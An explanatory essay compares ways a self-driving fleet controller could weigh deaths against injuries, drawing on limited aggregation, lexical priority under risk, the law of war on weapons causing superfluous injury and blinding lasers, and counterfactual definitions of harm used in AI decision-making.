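Alex Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) tries to explain two common judgements: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve argues that a person's claim can be added to others only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. As Schönherr explains, the test is whether that person could permissibly put their own claim first. A headache doesn't count against a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to cure their own headache. Paralysis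 does count if someone may save their own legs rather than a stranger's life.

This *limited aggregation* gives attractive results for the fleet. Compared with the current policy, policy C averts 3 deaths and adds 500 minor injuries. C is better because minor injuries don't count against deaths. Policy A averts 6 deaths and adds 50 disabling injuries, which do count, so A is worse if each disabling injury counts for more than 0.12 deaths.

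But adding an equal harm to both options can change which one is better. Suppose one route would break somebody's leg and another would give 1,000 people sore necks. If sore necks count against a broken leg, the controller might choose the route with the broken leg. Now suppose each route would also kill one person, a different person in each case. The sore necks no longer count, because they are too minor to count against a death. If a broken leg is serious enough to count against a death, the controller switches to the route with the sore necks, even though both routes cause one death. Patrick Tomlin has argued that limited aggregation breaks plausible rules of consistency, and Mann defends it against that criticism in *The relevance view*.

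Schönherr has a different objection. People may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life because the arm is theirs. Someone else making that choice, such as a fleet controller, has no such excuse. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, asks instead whether we could sympathise with a person's wish to put their own claim first. An outsider can apply that test, though a company would still have to decide which injuries pass it.

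### Fewest deaths first

A *strict priority rule* is much easier to program. It compares deaths first, disabling injuries only if deaths are equal, and minor injuries only if both are equal.

For the fleet, this rule picks policy A because A has 4 deaths and every other policy has more. The 90 disabling injuries don't affect the choice. Injuries matter only when deaths are exactly equal, and that will almost never happen with a controller that predicts 7.0001 deaths for one policy and 7.0002 for another. In practice, the company would have gone back to counting only deaths. Ranking disabling injuries first would pick B from these four policies, but the controller could then kill any number of people to prevent one disabling injury.

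Uncertainty makes this worse, because almost everything a vehicle does slightly changes somebody's chance of dying. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that risk makes strict priorities either absurdly demanding or irrelevant. If every chance of death takes priority, the controller must accept any number of paralysed people to reduce the risk of one death by one in a billion. A rule that covers only certain deaths would almost never apply, because deaths on the road are rarely certain in advance.

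A compromise that ignores very small risks can still let deaths add up. Suppose the company ignores any increase of less than one in a million in the chance of a death. A faster route that adds 0.6 in a million is then acceptable. Two such trips together add 1.2 in a million, which is not acceptable, even though each trip is. Huemer describes this kind of paradox. If the fleet makes ten million of these trips a year, the rule permits each one, and about six more people die.

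Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses other problems with ignoring improbable outcomes, including that whether an outcome is ignored depends on how the possibilities are divided up and not on how good or bad the outcome is. For instance, a controller could split a three-in-a-million risk of death into five smaller risks, one for each type of crash, and ignore them all because each falls below the limit. It would also ignore a crash with a probability just below the limit, whether the crash would kill one person or a busload.

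The company could avoid splitting by applying the limit to the whole year. Say it treats any difference of up to three deaths as a tie and then compares disabling injuries:

- A beats B, because it has 4 fewer deaths.
- B beats C, because they are within 3 deaths of each other and B has 4 fewer disabling injuries.
- C beats A, because they are also within 3 deaths of each other and C has 50 fewer disabling injuries.

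The current policy loses to B, so every policy loses to at least one other and the controller has no best choice. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) argues that attempts to build strict priorities into the precautionary principle lead to cycles like this one, to paralysis, or to treating the smallest possible difference as extremely important. Sorting the death counts into fixed bands, such as 0–4, 5–9 and 10–14, would remove the cycle. But the controller would pick A again, and it would accept any number of disabling injuries to reduce deaths from five to four.

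A more promising reply is to keep ordinary expected values, in which the controller multiplies each outcome's score by its probability. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that a moral absolutist can deal with risk by using standard expected utility theory. One way to combine the two is to limit how much minor injuries can add up to. For example, $m$ minor injuries could count as

$$\frac{m}{m + 1000}$$

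of a death. However large $m$ is, the total stays below 1, so no number of sore necks can outweigh a certain death. But 400 of them count as 0.29 of a death, so they can outweigh a one-in-ten chance of one. The controller therefore takes minor injuries into account all the time, not just when deaths are tied.

The drawback is that each extra victim counts for less than the one before. The first 1,000 minor injuries add 0.5 of a death, but going from 9,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.009, so the formula gives a controller that already injures thousands of people little incentive to avoid injuring another thousand. The total also depends on how the company groups its crashes. If 10,000 trips each cause one minor injury, the injuries count as 10 deaths when the company applies the formula to each trip and adds the results, but only 0.91 when it applies the formula to the whole year.

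Using a formula like this for disabling injuries would be a mistake. If such injuries could never count for more than one death in total, the 6 deaths policy A averts would outweigh any number of them.

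## How the law of war judges weapons that maim

A designer who distrusts both weights and strict priorities could forbid certain injuries outright. The law of war does something similar with weapons. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, but they may not use weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and several treaties ban particular weapons because of the wounds they cause.

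### From exploding bullets to a general rule

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. Four years later it changed the design so that the bullet would also explode in a human body. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, notes that the Tsar's government called a conference only after this second version appeared. The conference produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

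According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Weapons go beyond that aim if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". Either effect is enough, so a weapon that kills no one can still be unlawful because of what it does to the people it injures.

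The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 turned this reasoning into a general rule against weapons that cause *maux superflus*, or superfluous harms. The English translation was "superfluous injury" in 1899 and "unnecessary suffering" in 1907, though only the French text is authentic. Meyrowitz, in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, argues that "suffering" is too narrow, because the French also covers needless deaths. Article 35(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses both English phrases and extends the rule to methods of warfare.

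None of these texts explains how much suffering is necessary. In 1996 the International Court of Justice ruled that suffering is unnecessary if it exceeds the harm an army can't avoid causing in pursuit of legitimate military aims. According to *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, a survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross of what states say and do about the rule, states generally agree that it prohibits causing suffering that has no military purpose. Many also weigh the suffering against the military advantage, and some ask whether another weapon would serve the same purpose. It counts against a weapon if it inevitably causes death or serious permanent disability. But states disagree about whether the rule can make a weapon illegal without a specific treaty, and France and Russia told the court that it can't.

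Some weapons are easy to judge because they worsen injuries without doing more to take soldiers out of the fight. An ordinary bayonet already disables a soldier, and a serrated one only tears more flesh when it is pulled out. Fragments that X-rays can't detect make surgery harder after the wounded soldier has stopped fighting.

Incendiary bullets are harder to judge. In the First World War they were far more effective against aircraft than ordinary ammunition. Germany threatened to execute Allied airmen who used them, then adopted similar ammunition. Carnahan, who once reviewed weapons as a US Air Force lawyer, considers them lawful in air combat even though they make airmen's wounds worse, because destroying an aircraft is so valuable.

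W. Hays Parks, for decades the leading American authority on weapons law, proposed a test that favours the weapon in doubtful cases. Adams reports in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War* that a weapon fails this test only if the suffering it causes is "clearly disproportionate" to its objective. The US Defense Department's manual takes the same position. Anyone who applies the test has to weigh suffering against the objective, even if they never write the weights down.

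### Measuring what ordinary weapons do

In the 1990s the ICRC tried to base the rule on medical data instead. Its hospitals already used the Red Cross wound classification, which sorts wounds into three grades by size. Grade 1 is a small penetrating wound, grade 2 is typical of a bullet from a modern assault rifle, and grade 3 is anything larger.

Coupland (1996), in *The Effect of Weapons*, analysed the records of 17,068 people treated in ICRC hospitals in or near Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. These figures are for patients who arrived within a day of being hurt:

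| Cause of injury | Died in hospital | Average operations per survivor | Survivors who needed a transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments from shells, bombs or grenades | 4.2% | 1.9 | 14.2% |
| Bullets | 4.9% | 2.1 | 16.4% |
| Burns | 17.2% | 1.8 | 9.7% |
| Mines that cost the victim a leg | 6.4% | 4.0 | 74.9% |

Bullets and fragments have similar effects, while burns and buried mines stand out. Only 87 of the patients had burns, so that row is less certain. Coupland, a surgeon who had worked in all these hospitals, proposed using the effects of ordinary weapons as a baseline and counting any weapon whose effects exceeded it as causing unnecessary suffering.

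This became the SIrUS project, named for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". By then the ICRC had records of 26,636 injuries. Its hospitals couldn't count people who died before reaching them, so the project took figures for deaths in the field from military publications. The project found that explosive or projectile weapons that don't target a particular part of the body kill at most 22% of casualties in the field and at most 5% of those who reach hospital. Fewer than 10% of people who reach hospital alive have grade 3 wounds.

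Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause “Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering”*, sets out four criteria based on this baseline. A weapon breaks the rule if its design foreseeably has any one of these effects:

1. It causes a specific disease, an abnormal physical or mental state, or a specific permanent disability or disfigurement.
2. More than 25% of its victims die in the field, or more than 5% die in hospital.
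3. It inflicts grade 3 wounds.
4. It does damage for which doctors have no recognised and proven treatment.

Every weapon that states had already banned meets at least one criterion. For example, exploding bullets meet the second and third, and chemical weapons meet the first. Buried mines, which most states had not yet banned when the project began, meet the first three.

Each criterion applies on its own, so a weapon can't make up for failing one by doing well on another. A weapon that blinds everyone it hits but kills nobody fails the first criterion, and one that kills 40% of its victims and leaves the rest with scratches fails the second. A weighted sum could approve either weapon, depending on the weights.

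Below the limits, though, the criteria don't distinguish between better and worse weapons. A weapon redesigned to kill 24% of casualties in the field instead of 10% would still pass.

The data also don't determine where the limits should be. Coupland's 1996 proposals allowed up to 7% of patients to die in hospital, and mines that caused an amputation were within that limit. The later version lowered the limit to 5%, and those mines exceeded it, with an updated death rate of 6.2%. Ordinary bullets only just stay within the 10% baseline for grade 3 wounds. Their rate in the larger dataset was 9.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1% to 10.7%, so the true rate could be above the baseline.

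The baseline would also be wrong if the patients who reached ICRC hospitals were more or less severely hurt than other casualties. Coupland thought that fewer than 10% of casualties in these wars reached one, and that civilians had more trouble getting there than fighters did.

### How governments received the criteria

Doctors liked the idea. By April 1999, 13 national medical associations had endorsed the project. Governments were less enthusiastic.

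In January 2001 the ICRC held a meeting of experts on the SIrUS Project at Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists 20 participating states, including the United States, Russia and China. *New wars, new weapons* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) says the project's specific proposals were "not broadly accepted". This is strong evidence that the proposals failed, since Coupland had been one of their strongest supporters.

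According to McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, some experts criticised the wound classification, but the main objection was legal. Medical criteria provide "only half the equation", because nobody can tell whether an injury is superfluous without knowing what the weapon is for. McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army, was describing a balance between injury and purpose that military lawyers had always expected to strike.

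The ICRC had already tried to meet this objection in 1999 with a revised proposal. The revision asked states to check whether a weapon had any of the listed effects, weigh those effects against its military usefulness, and consider whether a lawful weapon without them could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The changes made the criteria easier for governments to accept, but they also allowed the trade-offs that the original had prevented, since a sufficiently useful weapon could now cause a specific permanent disability and still pass.

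The procedure for reviewing new weapons survived. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons are legal, and Daoust and colleagues report that all the experts at the meeting agreed on its importance. The experts concluded that reviews should be rigorous and draw on several disciplines, especially for weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways. The meeting also led to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. Medical data therefore became evidence for reviewers to consider, without fixed limits. This modest result depends on governments holding reviews, and Adams writes that very few of the 174 states now bound by Article 36 comply.

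### Whether it is better to blind than to kill

Lasers that blind people were the hardest case for both approaches. In 1988 the US Army's lawyers considered whether soldiers could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy on purpose, and concluded that they could. Parks prepared the memorandum, which appears in ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). It makes four main arguments:

- *Comparison.* Reviewers should compare a laser with other weapons on the battlefield. Bullets, shell fragments and mines also destroy eyes, but they often kill as well, so the laser is more humane.
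- *Duration.* Many lawful wounds last longer than the war, and no rule requires weapons to disable people only temporarily.
- *Severity.* US government disability tables rate blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities, not worse.
- *Consistency.* A laser aimed at a tank's equipment may lawfully blind soldiers riding on the outside. It would be odd if using the laser on a soldier walking ten metres away were a crime.

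The first argument and the SIrUS method both compare a new weapon with existing ones, but they reach opposite conclusions because they compare different things. The Army's lawyers asked whether other weapons ever cause blindness, and they do. The ICRC asked what injuries a weapon usually causes because of its design. A blinding laser is meant to hit eyes every time, whereas a shell fragment hits one only occasionally.

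Coupland points out that a rifle kills only about a quarter of its casualties. So "better blind than dead" is the wrong comparison for most of them, who would have survived being shot. Suppose that 100 soldiers would either be shot or blinded. Let $w$ be the weight of blindness and $u$ the average weight of a bullet wound that someone survives. The laser does less harm if

$$100w < 25 + 75u$$

If $u$ is 0.1, the laser does less harm than the rifle when $w$ is below 0.325. The laser therefore does less harm under the current disability weight for blindness, 0.187, but more under the older weight of 0.60. Coupland's point weakens the Army's argument, but refuting it also requires a judgement about how bad blindness is.

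The calculation also assumes that soldiers use lasers instead of rifles. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) argues that they would probably use both, blinding people first and then shooting them. If a quarter of the 100 soldiers still died and the rest were blinded, the harm would be $25 + 75w$, compared with $25 + 75u$ for rifles alone. Adding lasers would then increase the harm whenever blindness is worse than an average bullet wound. This is the more serious objection to the Army's argument, though it relies on a prediction about tactics.

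Coupland adds that sudden blindness has severe psychological effects, that doctors can't repair a retina damaged by a laser, and that societies would have to support large numbers of blind veterans. Carnahan replies that the burden on society is a good reason to negotiate a new treaty but doesn't affect whether a weapon breaks the existing rule. Carnahan also doubts there would be many blind veterans. The ICRC had suggested that if blinding became common practice, serious eye damage might account for 25% to 50% of all casualties. But a laser, like a rifle, has to be aimed, and among 12,958 war-wounded Afghans the ICRC had treated, only 23% had bullet wounds.

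### The paradox of nonlethal weapons

In *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons*, Allhoff finds it strange that the law sometimes lets soldiers kill an enemy but not disable one. An army may bomb its opponents, for example, but may not infect them with Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which causes fever and exhaustion but kills fewer than 1% of patients. Allhoff asks whether anyone really believes that blindness is worse than death, and the evidence on how people adapt to disabilities gives some reason to doubt that it is.

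But banning a weapon that blinds doesn't imply that blindness is worse than death. People who are shot at may survive, and a soldier with a bullet wound has a reasonable chance of recovering. The ban could also be justified if blinding lasers would mostly injure people whom nobody would otherwise have shot.

A "nonlethal" weapon may also fail to spare lives. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a chemical agent into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and 129 hostages died. Allhoff suggests that the forces may have used the agent incorrectly. Coupland is more pessimistic, because the difference between a drug and a poison is the dose, and nobody knows how to control the dose on a battlefield.

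The paradox is most troubling when the two options are death or disability for the same person. If a soldier will certainly shoot and kill an enemy unless allowed to blind them, a ban on blinding means the enemy dies. Some people think such restrictions discourage states from fighting at all, but Allhoff doubts it, given how willing states have been to kill.

### What the 1995 ban leaves out

In 1995, states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans laser weapons if one of their intended combat functions is to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or other corrective devices.

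The Protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. The threshold is a visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people see at 200 feet. The ban doesn't cover blinding that happens incidentally during a legitimate military use of lasers, such as against optical equipment. States must still take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people.

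These limits leave several kinds of eye injury outside the ban. A soldier who loses one eye but keeps good sight in the other isn't permanently blind under the definition, nor is one whose vision falls to 20/150. Soldiers looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight don't have unenhanced vision, so a weapon designed to attack these devices may lawfully blind them.

This last gap mattered to weapons developers. On 31 August 1995, the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day it announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind "unenhanced vision", the phrase Protocol IV later used. Human Rights Watch thought the Defense Department had worded its policy to protect its existing laser programmes. The Army classed the rifle-mounted laser as a weapon against optical equipment. But if the beam hit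 someone using binoculars, the lenses would survive and focus it onto the person's eye. In a 1994 legal memorandum, the Army had already concluded that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind wouldn't affect this laser, because any effect on people was "ancillary".

This is good evidence that developers check what a ban covers and design weapons that fall just outside it. It is weaker evidence that a ban leads them to invent new ways to injure people, because the laser programmes came before the ban's wording. The 1899 ban on "dum-dum" bullets, which expand on impact, is similarly limited evidence. Coupland notes that a faster bullet of a legal design could make equally large wounds, but doesn't claim that armies adopted faster bullets for that reason.

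Coupland proposes banning effects instead of technologies. A limit on grade 3 wounds would apply to any bullet, whatever its construction. But useful equipment sometimes has the same effect by accident. Soldiers use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, which can reduce civilian casualties, and a ban on all laser blinding might rule out these lasers. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted states to ban both blinding as a method of warfare and all tactical lasers that blind, but permit rangefinders that occasionally injured someone's eyes.

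Carnahan thought the Protocol was about right. A rifle designed to blind the naked eye would have little military value, so it probably breaks the general rule anyway. But a laser that damages a sniper's telescopic sight, and the eye behind it, stops the sniper more reliably than a leg wound would. The disagreement is partly about how much a soldier's eye matters compared with winning a fight, a question that no definition of blindness can settle.

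### Applying the law's tests to the fleet

Banning certain kinds of injury would be useful for the fleet in some cases. Suppose the company could change the front of its vehicles so that they killed fewer pedestrians but nearly always destroyed the knees of those they hit. A rule like the first SIrUS criterion would rule out the design, and engineers could apply it before anyone was hurt.

The same rule might not stop policy A, because the 90 people it disables have the same kinds of injury that road users have always had, only in greater numbers. The law on weapons mainly concerns the nature of an injury, and the St Petersburg preamble even accepts disabling "the greatest possible number of men" as a way to win. A fleet controller that followed this reasoning might score policy A as a success.

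A comparison with ordinary casualties is more useful, but it has to use the right figures. SIrUS measures the share of a weapon's casualties who die or suffer a certain kind of wound. Here are the equivalent shares for the fleet:

| Policy | Deaths per 100 casualties | Disabling injuries per 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| A | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 4.2 |

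If the company used the current policy's shares as separate limits, A would fail because of its disabling injuries, however few people it killed. But C looks best on both figures, mostly because it adds 500 minor injuries to the casualty total. A could pass the same way if it also gave 519 more people sore necks, which would lower its disabling injuries to just under 8.9 per 100 casualties.

Shares make sense for judging weapons because reviewers are judging a weapon's design, and the number of people hurt depends mostly on how an army uses it. A fleet controller affects both the number of crashes and their severity, so the company should set its limits per mile driven or per year.

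It would also need limits on both deaths and disabling injuries. If the company banned only disabling injuries, the controller could comply by making crashes more violent, killing people who would otherwise have been disabled. This is the worst form of Allhoff's paradox, and the second SIrUS criterion guards against it in weapons by limiting deaths separately.

The test of whether a less harmful method would achieve the same aim is also worth borrowing. All four policies carry the same passengers, and B causes fewer deaths and fewer injuries of each kind than the current policy, so the current policy's extra harm is unnecessary. But the test doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If the aim is to cut deaths to 4 a year, B isn't an equally effective alternative, because it causes 8. A controller that can choose how to describe its aim can make almost any injury look necessary.

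Military need is an even worse guide. The rule on unnecessary suffering protects soldiers from certain weapons, though their enemies are still allowed to try to kill them. Other rules protect civilians. Carnahan assumes, for the sake of argument, that half the pilots hit by an anti-aircraft laser would suffer serious eye injuries, and still considers the weapon lawful because it protects ships and destroys aircraft. Pedestrians aren't the company's enemies, and it has no comparable right to injure them to speed up deliveries.

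The exemption for incidental blinding would cause the most trouble, because it depends on separating what a weapon is designed to do from its other effects. The fleet's controller isn't designed to injure anyone, so every injury under policy A is incidental to its routes and speeds. A ban with that exemption would permit all 90 disabling injuries, even if the controller had predicted every one.

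## Harm compared with what, and to whom

A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life leaves that patient better off. A driver who swerves to avoid killing one pedestrian, and hits and disables another, leaves the second pedestrian much worse off. Both replace a death with a disabling injury, so a measure based only on total deaths and injuries gives them the same score.

Policy A, which averts 6 deaths and adds 50 disabling injuries, could involve either kind of trade. In version A1, the six people who would have died survive with disabling injuries, and 44 others who would have been unhurt also suffer disabling injuries. In version A2, the six escape unhurt, and all 50 injuries fall on other people. If everyone else fares the same as under the current policy, both versions have the same harm profile.

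### Worse off than otherwise

The *counterfactual comparative account* of harm distinguishes these cases. On this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on the whole, without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The surgeon's patient would have died without the amputation, so it is a benefit. A1 likewise benefits six of the people it leaves disabled. *Counterfactual harm* calls this the most widely accepted definition of harm.

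*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two problems that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers very serious for the counterfactual account of harm. One is *pre-emption*. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. In a more worrying version, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it, and the account implies that the drone did not harm the refugees.

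The other problem is *failing to benefit*. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it seems wrong to say Batman harmed him. The fleet company would face the same problem with every dangerous junction it could have paid to improve.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* turns the account into a formula, which compares each action with a chosen *default action*. Let $U_a$ be how well off a person is after action $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ how well off they would have been after the default. The expected harm and benefit are

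$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big] \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_a - U_{\bar a})\big]$$

The comparison comes before the averaging, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%.

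To calculate the harm, the paper assumes that three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to Treatment 2. Anyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, so it harms nobody. But half of the people with the allergy would have recovered if doctors had left them alone, so Treatment 2 harms 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of patients. For every 100 patients:

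| | Recover | Die | Harmed | Benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Benefit minus harm is 30 in both rows, which is the improvement on the 50 who would recover untreated. The paper proves that this always holds: the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the benefit minus the harm. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with slightly more extra benefit. A *harm-averse* system instead maximises

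$$U - \lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much extra weight harm gets. Such a system never chooses an action if another has at least as much expected utility and does less harm, so it would choose Treatment 1 over Treatment 2.

Another theorem concerns factual objectives, which ignore what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, some change in the environment will allow a system to maximise the objective while doing needless harm, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, with some overlap in how well they can turn out. The proof constructs two environments. Each action produces the same outcomes equally often in both, but one action harms more people than another in the first environment and fewer in the second. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments,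 so its ranking must be wrong in one of them.

The theorem shows that a suitable environment exists, but not that a system is likely to meet one. Needless harm in this sense need not mean more deaths. Treatment 2 saves as many people as Treatment 1, and patients who know nothing about their allergies have the same chance of recovery with either. The theorem matters only to someone who cares which patients die and what kills them. According to the paper, doctors do care and systematically favour Treatment 1.

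Avoiding this kind of harm can mean giving up little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% but the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

For the fleet, suppose the default is the current policy and a disabling injury has a weight of 0.1. These figures are in units of one death:

| Version | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
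|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 44 × 0.1 = 4.4 | 1 |
| A2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 1 |

A harm-averse controller would adopt A1 but not A2 only if it counted harm between 1.2 and about 1.23 times as heavily as benefit. The distinction matters little here because most of the injuries are to other people even in A1. It would matter much more for a policy whose only new disabling injuries were among people it had saved from death.

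### A default outcome instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues judge outcomes against a *default utility*, a level of well-being. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, which is called *contrastive* causation. When we test for this, we may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

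With a default utility, Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect them, so going without doesn't put him below the default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. *Counterfactual harm* gets similar results by choosing a suitable default action and, for pre-emption, by ignoring some of the action's indirect effects. Both approaches rely on somebody to make these choices sensibly.

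A later paper by the same three researchers, *Quantifying Harm*, measures the amount of harm as

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u') - u\big)$$

where $u$ is the person's actual utility, $u'$ is their utility under the alternative and $d$ is the default. If several alternatives meet the causal test, the one that gives the largest harm counts.

The two approaches disagree about the treatments. *Quantifying Harm* takes a cure as the default and compares all the options at once. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed later. We can extend the calculation to untreated patients. Half of them die, and 92% of those who die would have survived with at least one of the treatments, so withholding treatment harms 46%.

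| Option | Deaths per 100 | Harmed, using a default action | Harmed, using a default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The largest disagreement is about using no treatment as the default action. *Quantifying Harm* objects that a hospital that treats nobody would then harm nobody. A hospital that only minimised harm would prefer no treatment to Treatment 2, even though 30 more patients per 100 would die. The objection is weaker against a system that also counts benefits. The harm-averse formula ranks no treatment above Treatment 2 only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

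*Counterfactual harm* replies that Treatment 1 didn't harm the 16%, who would have died without it, but helped them less than Treatment 2 would have. The paper also describes an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, one sniper would have shot the soldier. Because he doesn't, another sniper shoots the soldier, who therefore dies either way. The method that solves the Batman case holds fixed that the first sniper didn't fire. On that assumption, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, which seems wrong.

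For the fleet, a default action is useful for checking whether a new policy makes anyone worse off. A default utility is better for judging the current policy, because someone who dies under that policy but would have lived under policy B can then count as a victim.

The choice of default utility can also determine whether a harm measure favors sacrificing one person to save others. *Quantifying Harm* describes a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. The paper argues that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. But this is true only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses. If their default is to stay alive in their current condition, the hospital harms all five by letting them die.

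### What a trial can't reveal

A trial gives each patient one treatment, so nobody sees what the other would have done for the same person. Trials of the two treatments would show that 50% of patients recover untreated and that 20% die with either treatment. They would not show how many of those who die would have recovered. We can only say that

$$P(\text{would recover untreated, but die if treated}) \le \min(0.5,\ 0.2) = 0.2$$

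The lowest possible figure is 0, since those who die might all have died anyway. Treatment 1 harms 0% and Treatment 2 harms 10%, but even an enormous trial would give both the same range of 0 to 20%. *Counterfactual harm* suggests using the upper bound when the true figure is unknown. This ensures the system is cautious enough, but it penalises Treatment 1 as heavily as Treatment 2.

The range can be very wide. In the craniectomy trial, 30.4% of the surgical group and 52.0% of the medical group died. Surgery may therefore have killed nobody who would have lived without it. It may also have killed as many as 30.4% of all patients, each of whom would have lived without it, while saving everyone who would have died. The death rates alone can't narrow this range, but doctors who know how the operation causes deaths can rule out some of the possibilities.

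A simulator can do better because it can run the same day twice, with the same pedestrians and random events. The company could then see who gets hurt under each policy, though the answer would be only as good as the simulation. The company couldn't learn what harm the controller predicts just by watching it drive. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an AI's beliefs about the harm its decisions may do can't be inferred from its behaviour alone.

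### Training with a penalty on harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to train a system on existing records. They subtract a penalty for the *harm rate*, the probability that an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would:

$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome} - \beta \times \text{harm rate}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the system more cautious. In the opening example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication in half the cases. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

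The method assumes that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and what happened next. It also needs a correlation between how well a patient would do with one treatment and how well the same patient would do with the other. This correlation can't be estimated from the data, and the harm rate depends heavily on it. Suppose a new treatment is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under both treatments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then 36% if the correlation is 0, 13% if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for the correlation.

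They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The penalty reduced the learned policy's estimated harm rate from 0.268 to between 0.065 and 0.130, a fall of 51% to 76%. It also lowered the average outcome by 6% to 19%, but that average remained well above that of the treatments in the records.

The harm rate without the penalty is 0.268 whatever the assumed correlation, although it should change under the researchers' formula. They seem to have varied the correlation when training the policies but not when evaluating them. If so, the test doesn't show how much the reported harm rates depend on the assumed correlation.

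A harm rate also ignores severity. Compared with the current policy, C gives about 500 more people minor injuries, while A2 disables 50 more. A penalty on the number of people harmed would be ten times as large for C, so it would push the controller towards disabling people. Li and colleagues also define a *harm value*, which measures the average size of the loss rather than its frequency. But using it still requires a severity scale, because the company must decide how much worse a disabling injury is than a sore neck.

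### When a safer policy has different victims

Counting individual victims can make a controller reject a policy that is safer for everyone. If policy B cuts speeds slightly, it changes when each vehicle reaches each junction. Fewer people get hurt, but they could be entirely different people from those who would have been hurt without it. If they were, B would have a benefit of 14 and a harm of 11.6, with disabling injuries weighted at 0.1 and minor ones left out. A controller that counted harm 1.25 times as heavily as benefit would reject B, because the weighted harm would be 14.5.

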